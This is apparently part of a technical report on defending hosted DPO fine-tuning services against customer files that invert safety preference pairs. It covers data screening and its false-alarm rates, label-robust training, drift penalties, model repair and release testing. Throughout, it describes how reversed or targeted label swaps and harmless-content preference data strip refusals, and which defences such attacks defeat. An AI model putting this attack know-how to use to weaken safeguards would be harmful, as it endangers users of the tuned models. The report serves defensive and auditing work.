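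Amazon's DPO guide for Nova likewise sets rules on format and size. Amazon appears to check content elsewhere in its service. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error message that automated tests can trigger when a job's materials may be inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS tells customers who receive it to check their data against Anthropic's usage policies and contact support if the problem persists. AWS does not say whether similar tests cover Nova, or how they would treat a preference pair.

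None of these four companies explains in its fine-tuning guides how it treats the rejected response. They may all have sensible rules that they prefer not to publish, and there is good reason to keep exact thresholds private. But they could tell customers whether the rejected response is allowed to contain harmful text without revealing much, and anyone preparing safety pairs needs to know.

An auditor with access to the provider's systems can check whether the screen uses the preference labels without relying on documentation. They can run the screen on a file of safety pairs, swap the labels, and run it again. If the results are identical, the screen does not use the labels.

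### Why most alarms will be false

Even a screen that reads labels correctly will mostly flag honest customers, because hostile ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are hostile. Its screen catches 95% of the hostile jobs (19) and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones (about 200), so only about 9% of the flagged jobs are hostile.

Those accuracy figures are optimistic. Egler and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 audit eight hostile and five honest training jobs, 20 times each, and measured how well it identified the hostile ones. The table applies their results to the same 10,000 jobs.

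| Screen | Hostile jobs caught, of 20 | Honest jobs flagged | Share of flagged jobs that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| Model reads the file: 23.1% detection, 1% false alarms | 5 | 100 | 4% |
| Model reads the file: 43.1% detection, 5% false alarms | 9 | 499 | 2% |
| Model reads the file and tests the trained model: 56.2% detection, 1% false alarms | 11 | 100 | 10% |

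These results don't directly estimate how well an audit would detect inverted pairs. Detection may be easier for inverted pairs, because they usually contain a plainly harmful answer next to its label, whereas Egler and colleagues used supervised training data and deliberately chose hostile jobs that content moderation would miss. Sonnet 4 is also a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably do better. But false alarms may be more common in practice. The 1% rate here represents one audit in 100, spread over only five benign files, and a provider with thousands of different customers will receive far stranger ones. One of the five, a dataset about proteins and disease, received high risk scores because the auditing model misclassified it as false medical information.

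Catching all 20 hostile jobs would barely change the hostile share of the assumed screen's alarms, but cutting its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to almost half.

A low false-alarm rate is hard to measure because the test data has errors of its own. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging text against written safety policies, reviewed cases in which the system had flagged content that a benchmark labelled as acceptable. A label was changed only if all three reviewers agreed with the system, and the reported flip rates were 14.67% and 14.44% for two established datasets. The reviewers could see the system's reasoning, which may have swayed them, and they didn't look for content wrongly labelled as unacceptable. But if the true figure is near 14%, a provider can't use such a dataset to determine whether its false-alarm rate is 2% or 0.2%. The provider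 would do better to have people label a sample of real customer files.

### Human review and customer history

Since 91% of flags fall on honest customers, a provider cannot reasonably suspend an account because of a flag alone, but it can have a person review each flagged file. If reviewers upheld 90% of the flags on hostile jobs in the example and 5% of the flags on honest ones, they would block about 17 hostile jobs and 10 honest ones, so 63% of the blocked jobs would be hostile. At an hour per file, the 219 reviews would take one person about six weeks.

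That calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the screen's. But people often struggle with the same cases that a classifier gets wrong, and a reviewer reading a phishing email has no more evidence of the customer's purpose than the classifier had. The reviewer can, however, ask the customer for an explanation. An honest security firm can provide one with little effort, and the provider can then try to verify it.

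Human review also requires access to the data, which cloud customers may not want to grant. Microsoft does not store training data for its safety evaluations and keeps only the final assessment of the model. This protects confidential files but leaves little to examine afterwards. Amazon's Bedrock service, like the Nova Forge checks described earlier, has no human review, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. However, AWS's newer wording for its European cloud allows it to store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances.

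Customer history can make a flag much more informative. Suppose new customers submit 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs, including 15 of the 20 hostile ones. The same screen flags about 34 of the new customers' jobs, and 42% of those are hostile. It also flags about 185 jobs from established customers, of which fewer than 3% are hostile. Reviewers should start with the new customers, but the provider should still screen established ones, since a quarter of the hostile jobs come from their accounts and an attacker may be using someone else's account.

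Repeated flags are weaker evidence of hostility than they would be if errors were independent. In that case, an honest customer would have only a 0.04% chance of being flagged on two jobs in a row, and 82% of customers flagged twice would be hostile. But an honest customer's files tend to resemble each other. Ayala's organization would presumably have failed the violence check every time it submitted its classifier data, for the same innocent reason. A second flag is stronger evidence if the file has changed, particularly if the provider explained the first problem and the customer resubmitted the same preferences in another form.

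AWS already looks for recurring behaviour as well as single violations when it monitors how customers use its models, including fine-tuned ones. A similar process would suit training files. A provider could also record its approval of a customer's purpose where the data check can use it, so that a moderation team doesn't have to justify its purpose again for every job. The approval should cover only particular kinds of content, so that permission to train on violent posts doesn't extend to preference pairs about malware.

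### Why screening cannot be the only check

All the content-based designs work only if the file contains something visibly harmful. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* reports that preference data with entirely harmless content can weaken refusals in hosted commercial models. A more accurate harm classifier would not solve this, because the text is harmless.

A smaller effect appeared in ordinary research data. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B on the 465 pairs that their rules had labelled, with no intention of weakening it. Its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, an improvement, but its refusals of toxic prompts also fell, from 86.1% to 85.0%. The drop in refusals of toxic prompts was small but consistent across five training runs. The detector only matches refusal phrases, so it cannot show whether the extra answers were dangerous. A screen built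 on the same rules would have passed these pairs.

Screening is still worth doing because the provider can use it to stop blatantly inverted files before training and to return accidentally inverted ones to customers with a useful explanation. But a clean result doesn't show that the trained model will be safe, so the provider also needs to limit how much training can change the model's refusals and test those refusals before giving the customer access.

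## Limiting what customer pairs can change during training

The provider can also set up the training run so that pairs that slip through screening do less damage. Several versions of DPO tolerate wrong labels. These help when an honest customer's file contains some mistakes, but they do little against a malicious customer who chose every label. The provider therefore also needs measures that work regardless of the labels.

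### Versions of DPO that tolerate wrong labels

An early version, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assumes that each label had the same known chance ε of being swapped, and that ε is below one half. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and L′ the loss with the labels exchanged. The corrected loss is

( (1 − ε) L − ε L′ ) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random swaps, this equals the loss on the correct labels. But the result is less precise. The bound on the error grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels swapped. This factor is 1.25 when 10% of labels are swapped, 2.5 at 30% and 10 at 45%. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

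Newer methods judge each pair separately. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, first train a model with plain DPO, then give each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. Pairs that the model agrees with keep a weight of 1, while pairs that it strongly contradicts get lower weights. The cycle then repeats. A pair with a weight of one half has no influence, and a pair with a weight of 0 counts as if its labels were reversed.

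The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and 19,852 general preference pairs. An automatic judge compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO on correct labels, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. With 30% of the labels swapped at random, plain DPO won 34.5% of comparisons, the corrected loss won 40.0% and reliability weighting won 55.1%. The weights were only a rough guide to which labels were wrong, since the method flagged about 30% of the swapped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

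### Discounting the pairs where a swap would matter most

Random mistakes are easier to handle than deliberate ones. Yang and colleagues designed their method for an attacker who chooses which labels to swap. It makes no attempt to find the wrong labels. Instead, it reduces the influence of the pairs where a wrong label would do the most damage, using the fixed gradient shift described earlier. The data owner first chooses K, an upper limit on the number of swapped pairs in a file of N pairs. The method then has four steps:

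1. Turn each response, together with its prompt, into a fixed list of numbers ψ(x, y).
2. Score the pair by s = β ‖ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)‖, which is beta times the distance between the two lists. The score is the same whichever response has the preferred label.
3. Rank the pairs from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Remove the top K pairs and run DPO on the rest, or keep them all and give the pair at rank r in the top K a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where τ sets how gentle the reduction is.

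In the main test of the down-weighting version, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The weights therefore rose from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 for the pair at rank K.

For the removal version, the guarantee compares the gradient used in training with the gradient of plain DPO on the full file with correct labels. The two differ by at most

Δ = B + K s₍K+1₎ / (N − K)

where B is the error from throwing away good pairs and s₍K+1₎ is the highest score that remains. B is itself at most 4βK/N. The bound covers any choice of up to K swaps, even by an attacker who knows how the defence works. It also limits the distance between the two sets of trained parameters to Δ/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves.

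The proof assumes a log-linear model that stays within a bounded region around the reference model during training. The guarantee also requires K to be at least the true number of swaps and smaller than N, but setting K too high discards more good data. Even when these assumptions hold, μ can be small, which makes the bound loose.

The main tests used 160,000 training pairs from a public dataset of Reddit preferences, with 30% of the labels swapped. The trained model was a simple scoring rule on top of fixed text features, not a full language model. The table gives its KL divergence from the model that plain DPO produced on the correct labels, a measure of distance that is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. The drift penalty discourages the parameters from moving away from the reference model.

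| Training method | Random swaps | Swaps on the highest-scoring pairs | Swaps aimed at a chosen target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Removal | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Down-weighting | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Drift penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal with drift penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Corrected loss for random swaps | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

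Removal did very well when the attacker had swapped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because only 42% of the swapped pairs were among the top K and it discarded many good pairs. The corrected loss was the best method for random swaps and the worst for targeted ones, so a data owner has to know what sort of error to expect.

Removal also distorts training on clean data. With K still set to 48,000, it moved the model 0.018 from the plain DPO result, while down-weighting moved it 0.007. The distortion could be greater for customers who are teaching a model to refuse. Refusals differ greatly from harmful answers, so safety pairs may well get some of the highest scores in a mixed file, and the method would then remove them first. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

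### When the customer wrote every label

Suppose a file has 1,000 pairs. If K is 100, the method keeps 900 pairs, of which at most 100 are swapped. If K is 500, it keeps 500, and all of them could be swapped. If K is 1,000, nothing is left to train on. The guarantee is therefore useful only when swapped pairs are a fairly small minority. An honest company can reasonably assume this about its annotators' mistakes, but a hostile customer can swap all 1,000 pairs without changing the scores.

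Reliability weighting has a similar limit. Luo and colleagues show that their model fits a file and its complete reversal equally well, provided every weight w becomes 1 − w. Their method favors the given labels by starting from a model trained on them and penalizing each pair that it reverses. On a file of inverted pairs, the starting model would tend to agree with the labels, so most weights would stay at 1 and training would amount to reversed DPO.

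Even a minority of inverted pairs can defeat these methods if they are all on one subject. Suppose a file has 950 pairs about tone and 50 inverted pairs on harmful prompts. Only 5% of the labels are inverted, but the file has no other pairs on harmful prompts to contradict them. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. A minority of swaps concentrated on one kind of comparison can pull the starting model the wrong way, and their method then stays near that model.

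The missing information has to come from outside the file. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each pair was swapped, and its convergence guarantee requires an accurate starting model. A provider could supply one that already ranks refusals above harmful answers. But the provider would then be using its own model to judge which labels were wrong, which would produce the same errors as the screens in the previous section. It might also treat legitimate pairs meant to reduce over-refusal as mislabeled.

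A provider could still offer label-robust training to customers whose labels come from many annotators or from users' clicks, but it should not count this training as a safety control.

### Adding the provider's own safety pairs

A provider can mix its own safety pairs into every fine-tuning job. In DPO, these pairs have more influence on training when refusals start to weaken, because a pair's gradient weight rises as its margin falls.

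The effect depends on how many safety pairs the provider adds. The balance point worked out earlier for repeated copies of one pair gives a rough estimate. If a file has n inverted copies and the provider adds s correct ones, training settles where the margin in favour of refusing is log(s/n). Against 1,000 inverted copies, adding 100 correct ones gives a margin of −2.3, which still favours the harmful answer. Adding 1,000 gives 0, and adding 3,000 gives 1.1. The provider can get the same effect from fewer pairs by giving each one more weight.

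Real safety pairs will have different prompts from the customer's, so they have to protect refusals by generalising. How well they do this is uncertain. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zbib and colleagues trained on safety pairs and inverted pairs together. In the Arabic experiments by Zbib and colleagues, three of the four models refused fewer harmful prompts after training on equal numbers of safety pairs and over-refusal pairs, even though the training data contained no inverted pairs.

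The choice of safety pairs matters too. Zhang and colleagues tested three datasets for repairing damaged models, and pairs that set a plain refusal against a harmful answer worked best. The comparison favored those pairs, because they were the same ones that had caused the damage, with the labels corrected. But the result is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that training on pairs of two similar refusals can reduce refusing. A provider could also add supervised examples of refusals, which Zhao and colleagues found protected better than DPO against attackers who supplied the opening words of a harmful answer.

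The main drawback is over-refusal. When Xue and colleagues trained a model only on refusing harmful prompts, it also refused every harmless rewrite of those prompts. A provider should therefore add closely matched harmless prompts with helpful answers, though this lengthens training and adds data to maintain. A customer who wants fewer needless refusals may still find that the provider's pairs cancel out part of what they paid for.

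### Limits on beta and training length

A higher minimum beta makes the push from each pair fade sooner. At 0.001, the lowest value Amazon accepts, the gap between the two responses must grow 100 times as far as at 0.1 before the push fades by the same proportion. A higher minimum also gives customers less flexibility, because training a model to write in a very unusual style requires a large change too.

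The evidence that beta protects refusals is weak, since the models that resisted reversed DPO in the experiments by Yi and colleagues also resisted it at smaller beta values. A minimum beta has no effect on ORPO.

Training length is a more direct limit. Each step can move the model only so far, so the total movement depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The guarantee from Yang and colleagues has the same form. After T steps with learning rate η, the distance between a run on swapped labels and a run on correct ones is at most

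Δ ( 1 − (1 − ημ)^T ) / μ

Early in training the bound is close to ηTΔ, so halving the number of steps roughly halves it. Later the bound levels off, and a shorter run makes little difference.

A cap on epochs alone is too loose because the number of steps in an epoch grows with the dataset. At 10 pairs per step, one epoch takes 100 steps for 1,000 pairs but a million steps for 10 million pairs. The provider should cap both the learning rate and the total number of steps. It could set lower caps for jobs in which the data screen counts many pairs that mark a refusal as the rejected response.

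A cap that leaves the service useful is unlikely to be enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that supervised training on very few harmful examples was enough to weaken three of their four models. Even a short supervised stage can therefore do harm, so a provider that lets customers run one before DPO must limit both stages.

Shorter training can also hinder label-robust methods, which find suspect labels by checking them against a partly trained model. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, 17% to 42% of the pairs flagged after one epoch had actually been swapped, depending on the run, compared with 24% to 50% of those flagged after two.

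### Penalising drift on harmful prompts

DPO's derivation already includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but the DPO loss is calculated only on the two responses in each pair. It contains no direct check on how the model responds to other prompts. A provider can add one by collecting a set of harmful prompts h that the original model refuses and training on

L + γ × average of KL( p₀(· | h) ‖ p(· | h) )

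The KL term is zero when the tuned model responds to these prompts exactly as the original does, and γ sets how heavily any difference is penalized. The provider can save computation by having the original model write its refusals once, then comparing the two models' next-word probabilities along those texts. The customer's pairs can still change the model's tone or format on other prompts. Unlike label-robust DPO, this method does not require any of the customer's labels to be correct.

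Yang and colleagues tested a similar but cruder drift penalty. It adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the model's parameters and θ₀ is the reference model's, so it discourages every change, whatever the prompt. Under the targeted attack, it cut the distance from the clean result from 0.289 to 0.130. But it moved the model by 0.069 when no labels were wrong, and it more than doubled the distance under random swaps. In smaller tests on three datasets, it did more harm than good when only 5% of the labels were swapped.

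The penalty was also less sensitive than removal to a wrong guess about K. On a subset of the Reddit data with 20% of labels swapped, plain DPO ended 0.074 from the clean result. The penalty alone reduced the gap to 0.039, and adding removal with K set at 32% of the file reduced it only to 0.036. Most of the protection in that test came from the penalty, which needs no estimate of how many labels are wrong.

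These results come from small models on fixed text features, and they measure closeness to a model trained on correct labels. They don't measure refusals. They support the general idea of limiting drift, but a provider can't use them to decide how large γ should be.

A penalty on harmful prompts protects refusals only on prompts similar enough to the ones it uses, so those must cover many subjects and languages. It may also preserve over-refusal, because the gradients for refusing harmful prompts overlap with those for refusing harmless ones that look risky. The provider should keep the penalty's prompts out of its release test, since a model trained to keep refusing them will look safer on the test than it is on other prompts.

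### Repairing a model after training

Realignment is further safety training for a model whose refusals have already weakened. Zhang and colleagues damaged Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with six methods, then tried each of the six to repair every damaged version. They used 950 pairs from safe-rlhf, a public safety dataset, and repeated the experiment with 500 pairs from another, hh-rlhf.

DPO was the strongest repair method overall. With safe-rlhf, it cut the share of unsafe replies from the damaged Llama models by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with 25 for ORPO and 22 for supervised training with LoRA. But that average includes two complete failures. The table shows the results of using DPO to repair Llama 3.1. The shares after repair are approximate because the paper reports rounded changes, and the usefulness column gives the change in average score, out of 100, on four tests of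 general ability.

| Method that caused the damage | Unsafe replies before repair | After DPO repair with safe-rlhf | Change in usefulness with safe-rlhf | After DPO repair with hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74% | 74% | −11.85 | 69% |
| QLoRA | 68% | 70% | −3.98 | 66% |
| AdaLoRA | 76% | 0% | −9.85 | 7% |
| IA3 | 52% | 0% | −8.45 | 11% |
| Reversed DPO | 41% | 4% | −4.28 | 17% |
| ORPO | 76% | 0% | −8.74 | 65% |

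After LoRA training had damaged the model, repairing it with DPO lowered its usefulness by almost 12 points and made it no safer. ORPO, the best alternative, reduced unsafe replies to about 42%, still above the original model's 35%. This is a problem for services that recommend supervised training before DPO, since LoRA is a common way to run that first stage. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the repair failed in these two cases.

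They describe the loss of usefulness as slight, but on Llama it averaged almost 8 points with safe-rlhf. Some other repairs reduced usefulness even more. Zhang and colleagues report that LoRA training on hh-rlhf lowered one damaged Llama model's score from 77.52 to 55.78, which they attribute to the model becoming worse at following instructions.

The near-zero results also need caution. The original Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to 35% of these questions, so a model at 0% differs greatly from the original. It may be safer, or it may now refuse many harmless requests as well. The study did not measure over-refusal, so its results don't show which.

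The choice of repair data mattered as much as the method. After damage from ORPO, DPO repair with safe-rlhf removed nearly all unsafe replies, but with hh-rlhf it left 65%. According to the paper's text, DPO was the best repair method with hh-rlhf except after LoRA and QLoRA damage. But the paper's results show that ORPO damage was also an exception, since LoRA then reduced unsafe replies by 27 points and DPO by only 11.

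Gemma 2 was harder to repair. After ORPO had raised its unsafe replies to 80%, DPO with safe-rlhf brought them down to about 41%. After reversed DPO had raised them to 23%, the same repair left them at about 26%, although hh-rlhf brought them down to about 15%. Repair could also make a safe model unsafe. IA3 had left Gemma 2 with only 2% unsafe replies, and repairing that version with ORPO on safe-rlhf raised them to about 42%.

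A likely reason is that the preferred response in these datasets is only the safer of two and may still be harmful. ORPO and supervised training teach a model to imitate that response, whereas DPO teaches it the difference between the two responses. A provider should therefore not run a repair on every model as a precaution, and should check that the preferred responses in its repair data are safe.

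#### Repair or start again?

Zhang and colleagues studied a defender who receives a damaged model from a stranger and knows nothing about its history. A hosted provider is in a much better position because it has the original model, the customer's file and a record of every stage of training. If the service trained an adapter, the provider can delete it and return to the original weights without losing any safety or general ability. The customer loses the tuning, which is the right result when the file is full of inverted pairs.

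Repair makes more sense when an honest customer's tuning is valuable and has weakened refusals only a little. The provider could try using the original model as the reference for the repair. In the study, DPO measured change from the damaged model, so each safety pair started with a margin of zero. If DPO measured change from the original model instead, a pair on which refusals had weakened would start with a negative margin and produce a stronger training update. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, so a provider would have to test whether it helps.

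If a customer inverts a file by mistake, the provider should run the corrected file on a fresh copy of the original model rather than continue training the same one. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar to continued training on Llama 3.1, alternating ORPO on inverted pairs with ORPO on the same pairs labelled correctly for five rounds. The corrected labels made the model much safer each time, but they did not undo the earlier training. The share of unsafe replies after each repair rose gradually from round to round, and general ability fell modestly.

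## Testing the trained model before release

In a release test, the provider gives the trained model a set of prompts and grades its answers. Because the test checks the model's behavior rather than its training pairs, it can catch damage that data screening misses. This includes damage from preference data with entirely harmless content, from a supervised stage that ran before the DPO job, and from pairs meant to reduce over-refusal that also weakened other refusals.

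A test can only catch behaviour that its prompts bring out. When the auditing model used by Egler and colleagues could only run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, it identified 19.4% of the hostile jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. It identified 35.6% when it could also read the training file and question both models, and 56.2% with its full set of tools, which let it summarise the whole file, run code and adapt the test prompts to what it had found. Some of the hostile models gave harmful answers only to prompts in a special form. The auditor could learn that form from the file, but a fixed test would not include it.

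Inverted pairs should be easier to catch by testing the trained model, because they weaken its refusals of ordinary harmful requests. In the experiments by Yi and colleagues, the damage spread to test prompts unlike those in the training file. The tester should still have the customer's file available.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft test

OpenAI grades each tuned model in 13 categories. They cover hate, threats, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda, instructions for illicit acts, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and sensitive data. Some of these topics are split into two categories. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance and blocks any model that falls short in even one. The customer can see which categories the model failed and decide what training data to add.

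Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and grades the replies for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If harmful replies exceed what Microsoft calls an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft tells the customer which categories failed and doesn't charge for the training run. It keeps only the verdict on whether the model is deployable. The four categories don't explicitly include illicit acts in general, so an auditor should ask whether Microsoft tests for those elsewhere.

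The release test uses Azure's built-in safety metrics, which are probably similar to the safety evaluators Microsoft offers customers. These evaluators score a reply's severity from 0 to 7 and, by default, pass anything up to 3. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* compares the automated grader's scores with people's on 500 English texts for each type of harm. The scores matched often on sexual content and self-harm, and less often on violence and hate. Microsoft gives no figures, and its loosest definition of a match allowed scores two levels apart. Under that definition, a human score of 5 and an automated score of 3 would match, even though 5 fails and 3 passes. The note advises having a person review the results before deployment.

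Neither company publishes its pass thresholds, the number of prompts in its test, or how often the test blocks a sound model or passes a damaged one. Their fine-tuning guides also don't mention comparing the tuned model with the original or measuring over-refusal. Keeping the prompts private makes sense, because a customer could otherwise train on them. The number of prompts and the error rates are less sensitive, and an auditor can't judge the test without them.

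A post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, suggests that false alarms happen. A customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model fine-tuned to plan data analyses had failed the release test, although an earlier model trained on the same data, with the same settings and random seed, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, but didn't give a cause.

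### Comparing the tuned model with the original

The provider should run the original and the tuned model on the same harmful and harmless prompts. Microsoft already offers its customers a tool for comparing the two side by side. The harmless prompts should include some that look risky, as in XSTest, because models rarely refuse ordinary ones.

A provider needs a ceiling on the harmful-compliance rate and a separate limit on how far training may raise it. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to 35.1% of the questions before any training and 41.5% after reversed DPO. On that test, a ceiling of 20% would block even the original model, while a ceiling of 45% would pass the damaged one. The 45% ceiling would also pass Gemma 2, whose rate rose tenfold to 22.6%.

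Testing both models on the same prompts makes a rise in harmful answers easier to detect. Suppose the original model answers 6 of 300 harmful prompts and the tuned model answers 18, including 3 that the original also answered. The tuned model then newly answers 15 prompts and newly refuses 3. If training had made no real difference, these 18 changes would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used to compare ten models on 1,445 prompts.

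Testing both models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in Llama 3.1, a provider would need about 900 prompts for each model if the two got different prompts, but just under 300 if they got the same ones and the verdict changed on 15% of them.

The choice of test prompts can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems. The tuned model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful prompts from another collection. A provider should draw prompts from several sources and choose them before it sees any results.

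Some of the other models in that study wrote nonsense. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. The model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but much of that rise was probably spurious. By contrast, the 13B Llama model broken by reversed DPO looked safe because it could hardly answer at all. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability.

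Safety scores also depend partly on chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the same test five times on each of several models and found that scores generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals. Changing the random seed used in training could affect scores even more. With one dataset, Llama-3.2-1B had a harmful-compliance rate of 73% or 82%, depending on the seed. The provider should therefore test the exact model that the customer will use, with several answers to each prompt, and should not rely on a pass from an earlier job.

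### Checking the automated judge

A provider with thousands of jobs needs an automated judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the reported rate. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, q₁ the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of acceptable answers that it passes. On average, the judge will report a rate of

p = θ q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for the true rate:

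θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

They estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample of human-labelled answers, and their confidence interval accounts for the sample size.

False alarms matter most when the model is nearly safe. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that handle audio, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 harmful answers, but also 43 of the 314 safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag 14.5% of the answers from a model that actually answers 1% of harmful prompts, and 16.2% from one that answers 3%, so a threefold increase in harmful answers would look like a minor fluctuation.

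The formula can correct this if the error rates are exact, but a small error in q₀ would obscure a true rate of 1%. At low rates, it is simpler to have people read every answer the judge flags (here, fewer than 50 in 300) and a random sample of the answers it passes.

Judges do worse in harder conditions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Most of the answers were to prompts designed to defeat refusals, so a release test that uses plain prompts should have fewer false alarms.

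People should label answers from both the tuned model and the original, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying the judge's error rates on one model to both can reverse the result of a comparison. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so a judge's error rates could also differ between a tuned model and its original.

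Human checks are most useful where LLM judges disagree. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found six judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice answers unsafe, unlike the other five judges. Policy-breaking advice is one of OpenAI's 13 categories, so OpenAI's results in that category may depend heavily on the choice of judge.

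### Reading the two rates together

The provider should report harmful compliance and over-refusal side by side and never merge them into one score. Suppose training cuts over-refusal from 20% to 5% but raises harmful compliance from 2% to 12%. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the share of correct responses rises from 89% to 91.5%, even though the model now answers six times as many harmful requests.

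| Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Likely meaning | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | Falls | The customer has corrected needless refusals | Release |
| Rises | Falls | The model refuses less of everything; the file may contain inverted pairs or only over-refusal pairs | Block, and review the file |
| Rises | Little change | The model has lost refusals of harmful prompts in particular, which points towards inverted pairs | Block, and review the file |
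| Rises | Rises | The customer may have swapped the labels in the whole file, or the model may be incoherent | Block, read some answers, and ask the customer |
| No rise | Rises | The model refuses more of everything | Release if the customer wants it, with a warning |
| No rise | Little change | Training has not affected refusals measurably | Release if the level is acceptable |

These readings assume that the model still writes coherent answers and that the test was large enough to detect a rise. The causes they give are only likely, and confirming them requires checking the file.

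Customers will object most to a blocked release when over-refusal has fallen, because the model does what they paid for. The provider should still block the release, whatever the customer intended. It can show the customer how often the model answers harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones, and offer to train a fresh copy with added safety pairs or a drift penalty. If a company has swapped the labels in a file of safety pairs and over-refusal pairs, its model may answer harmful prompts and refuse harmless ones.

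### How many prompts does a clean result need?

If a model's true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 prompts, r is 0.99%, so a clean result means the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Drug researchers approximate this limit as 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the subgroup's size.

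If a provider runs a test like OpenAI's and splits 300 prompts over 13 categories, each category gets about 23. If the model answers none of the harmful prompts in a category, the provider can only conclude with 95% confidence that the model's rate of answering them is below about 12%. A model that answers 10% of the harmful prompts in one category would still have a 9% chance of answering none of the 23 in the test.

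The 12% limit applies to one category at a time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that such limits can be calculated at other confidence levels. To be 95% confident about all 13 categories at once, the provider needs about 99.6% confidence in each, which raises the limit to 21%.

| Clean result | Limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 300 prompts, taken together | 1% |
| 23 prompts in one category | 12% |
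| 23 prompts in each of 13 categories, all limits holding at once | 21% |
| 300 prompts in each of 13 categories (3,900 in all), one category at a time | 1% |
| 554 prompts in each of 13 categories (about 7,200 in all), all limits holding at once | 1% |

The usual error bar for a percentage shrinks to zero when a test finds no failures, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that it can also be too narrow when some answers fail. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. They also warn about groups of related questions. A provider learns less from ten rewordings of one harmful request than from ten different requests, so 300 prompts built from 30 requests give much weaker assurance than the formula suggests.

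Demanding a perfect score would not solve the problem of small categories. A model with a true failure rate of 1% everywhere would have only a 5% chance of passing all 299 prompts. If the provider instead allowed two failures per category, that model would pass about 98% of the time, but a model that failed on 10% of prompts in one category would still pass that category 59% of the time. An auditor therefore can't tell from a threshold alone whether a test is strict. The provider could measure how often the test wrongly rejects or wrongly passes a model by running it repeatedly on the original model and on models that it has deliberately weakened and kept off its public service.

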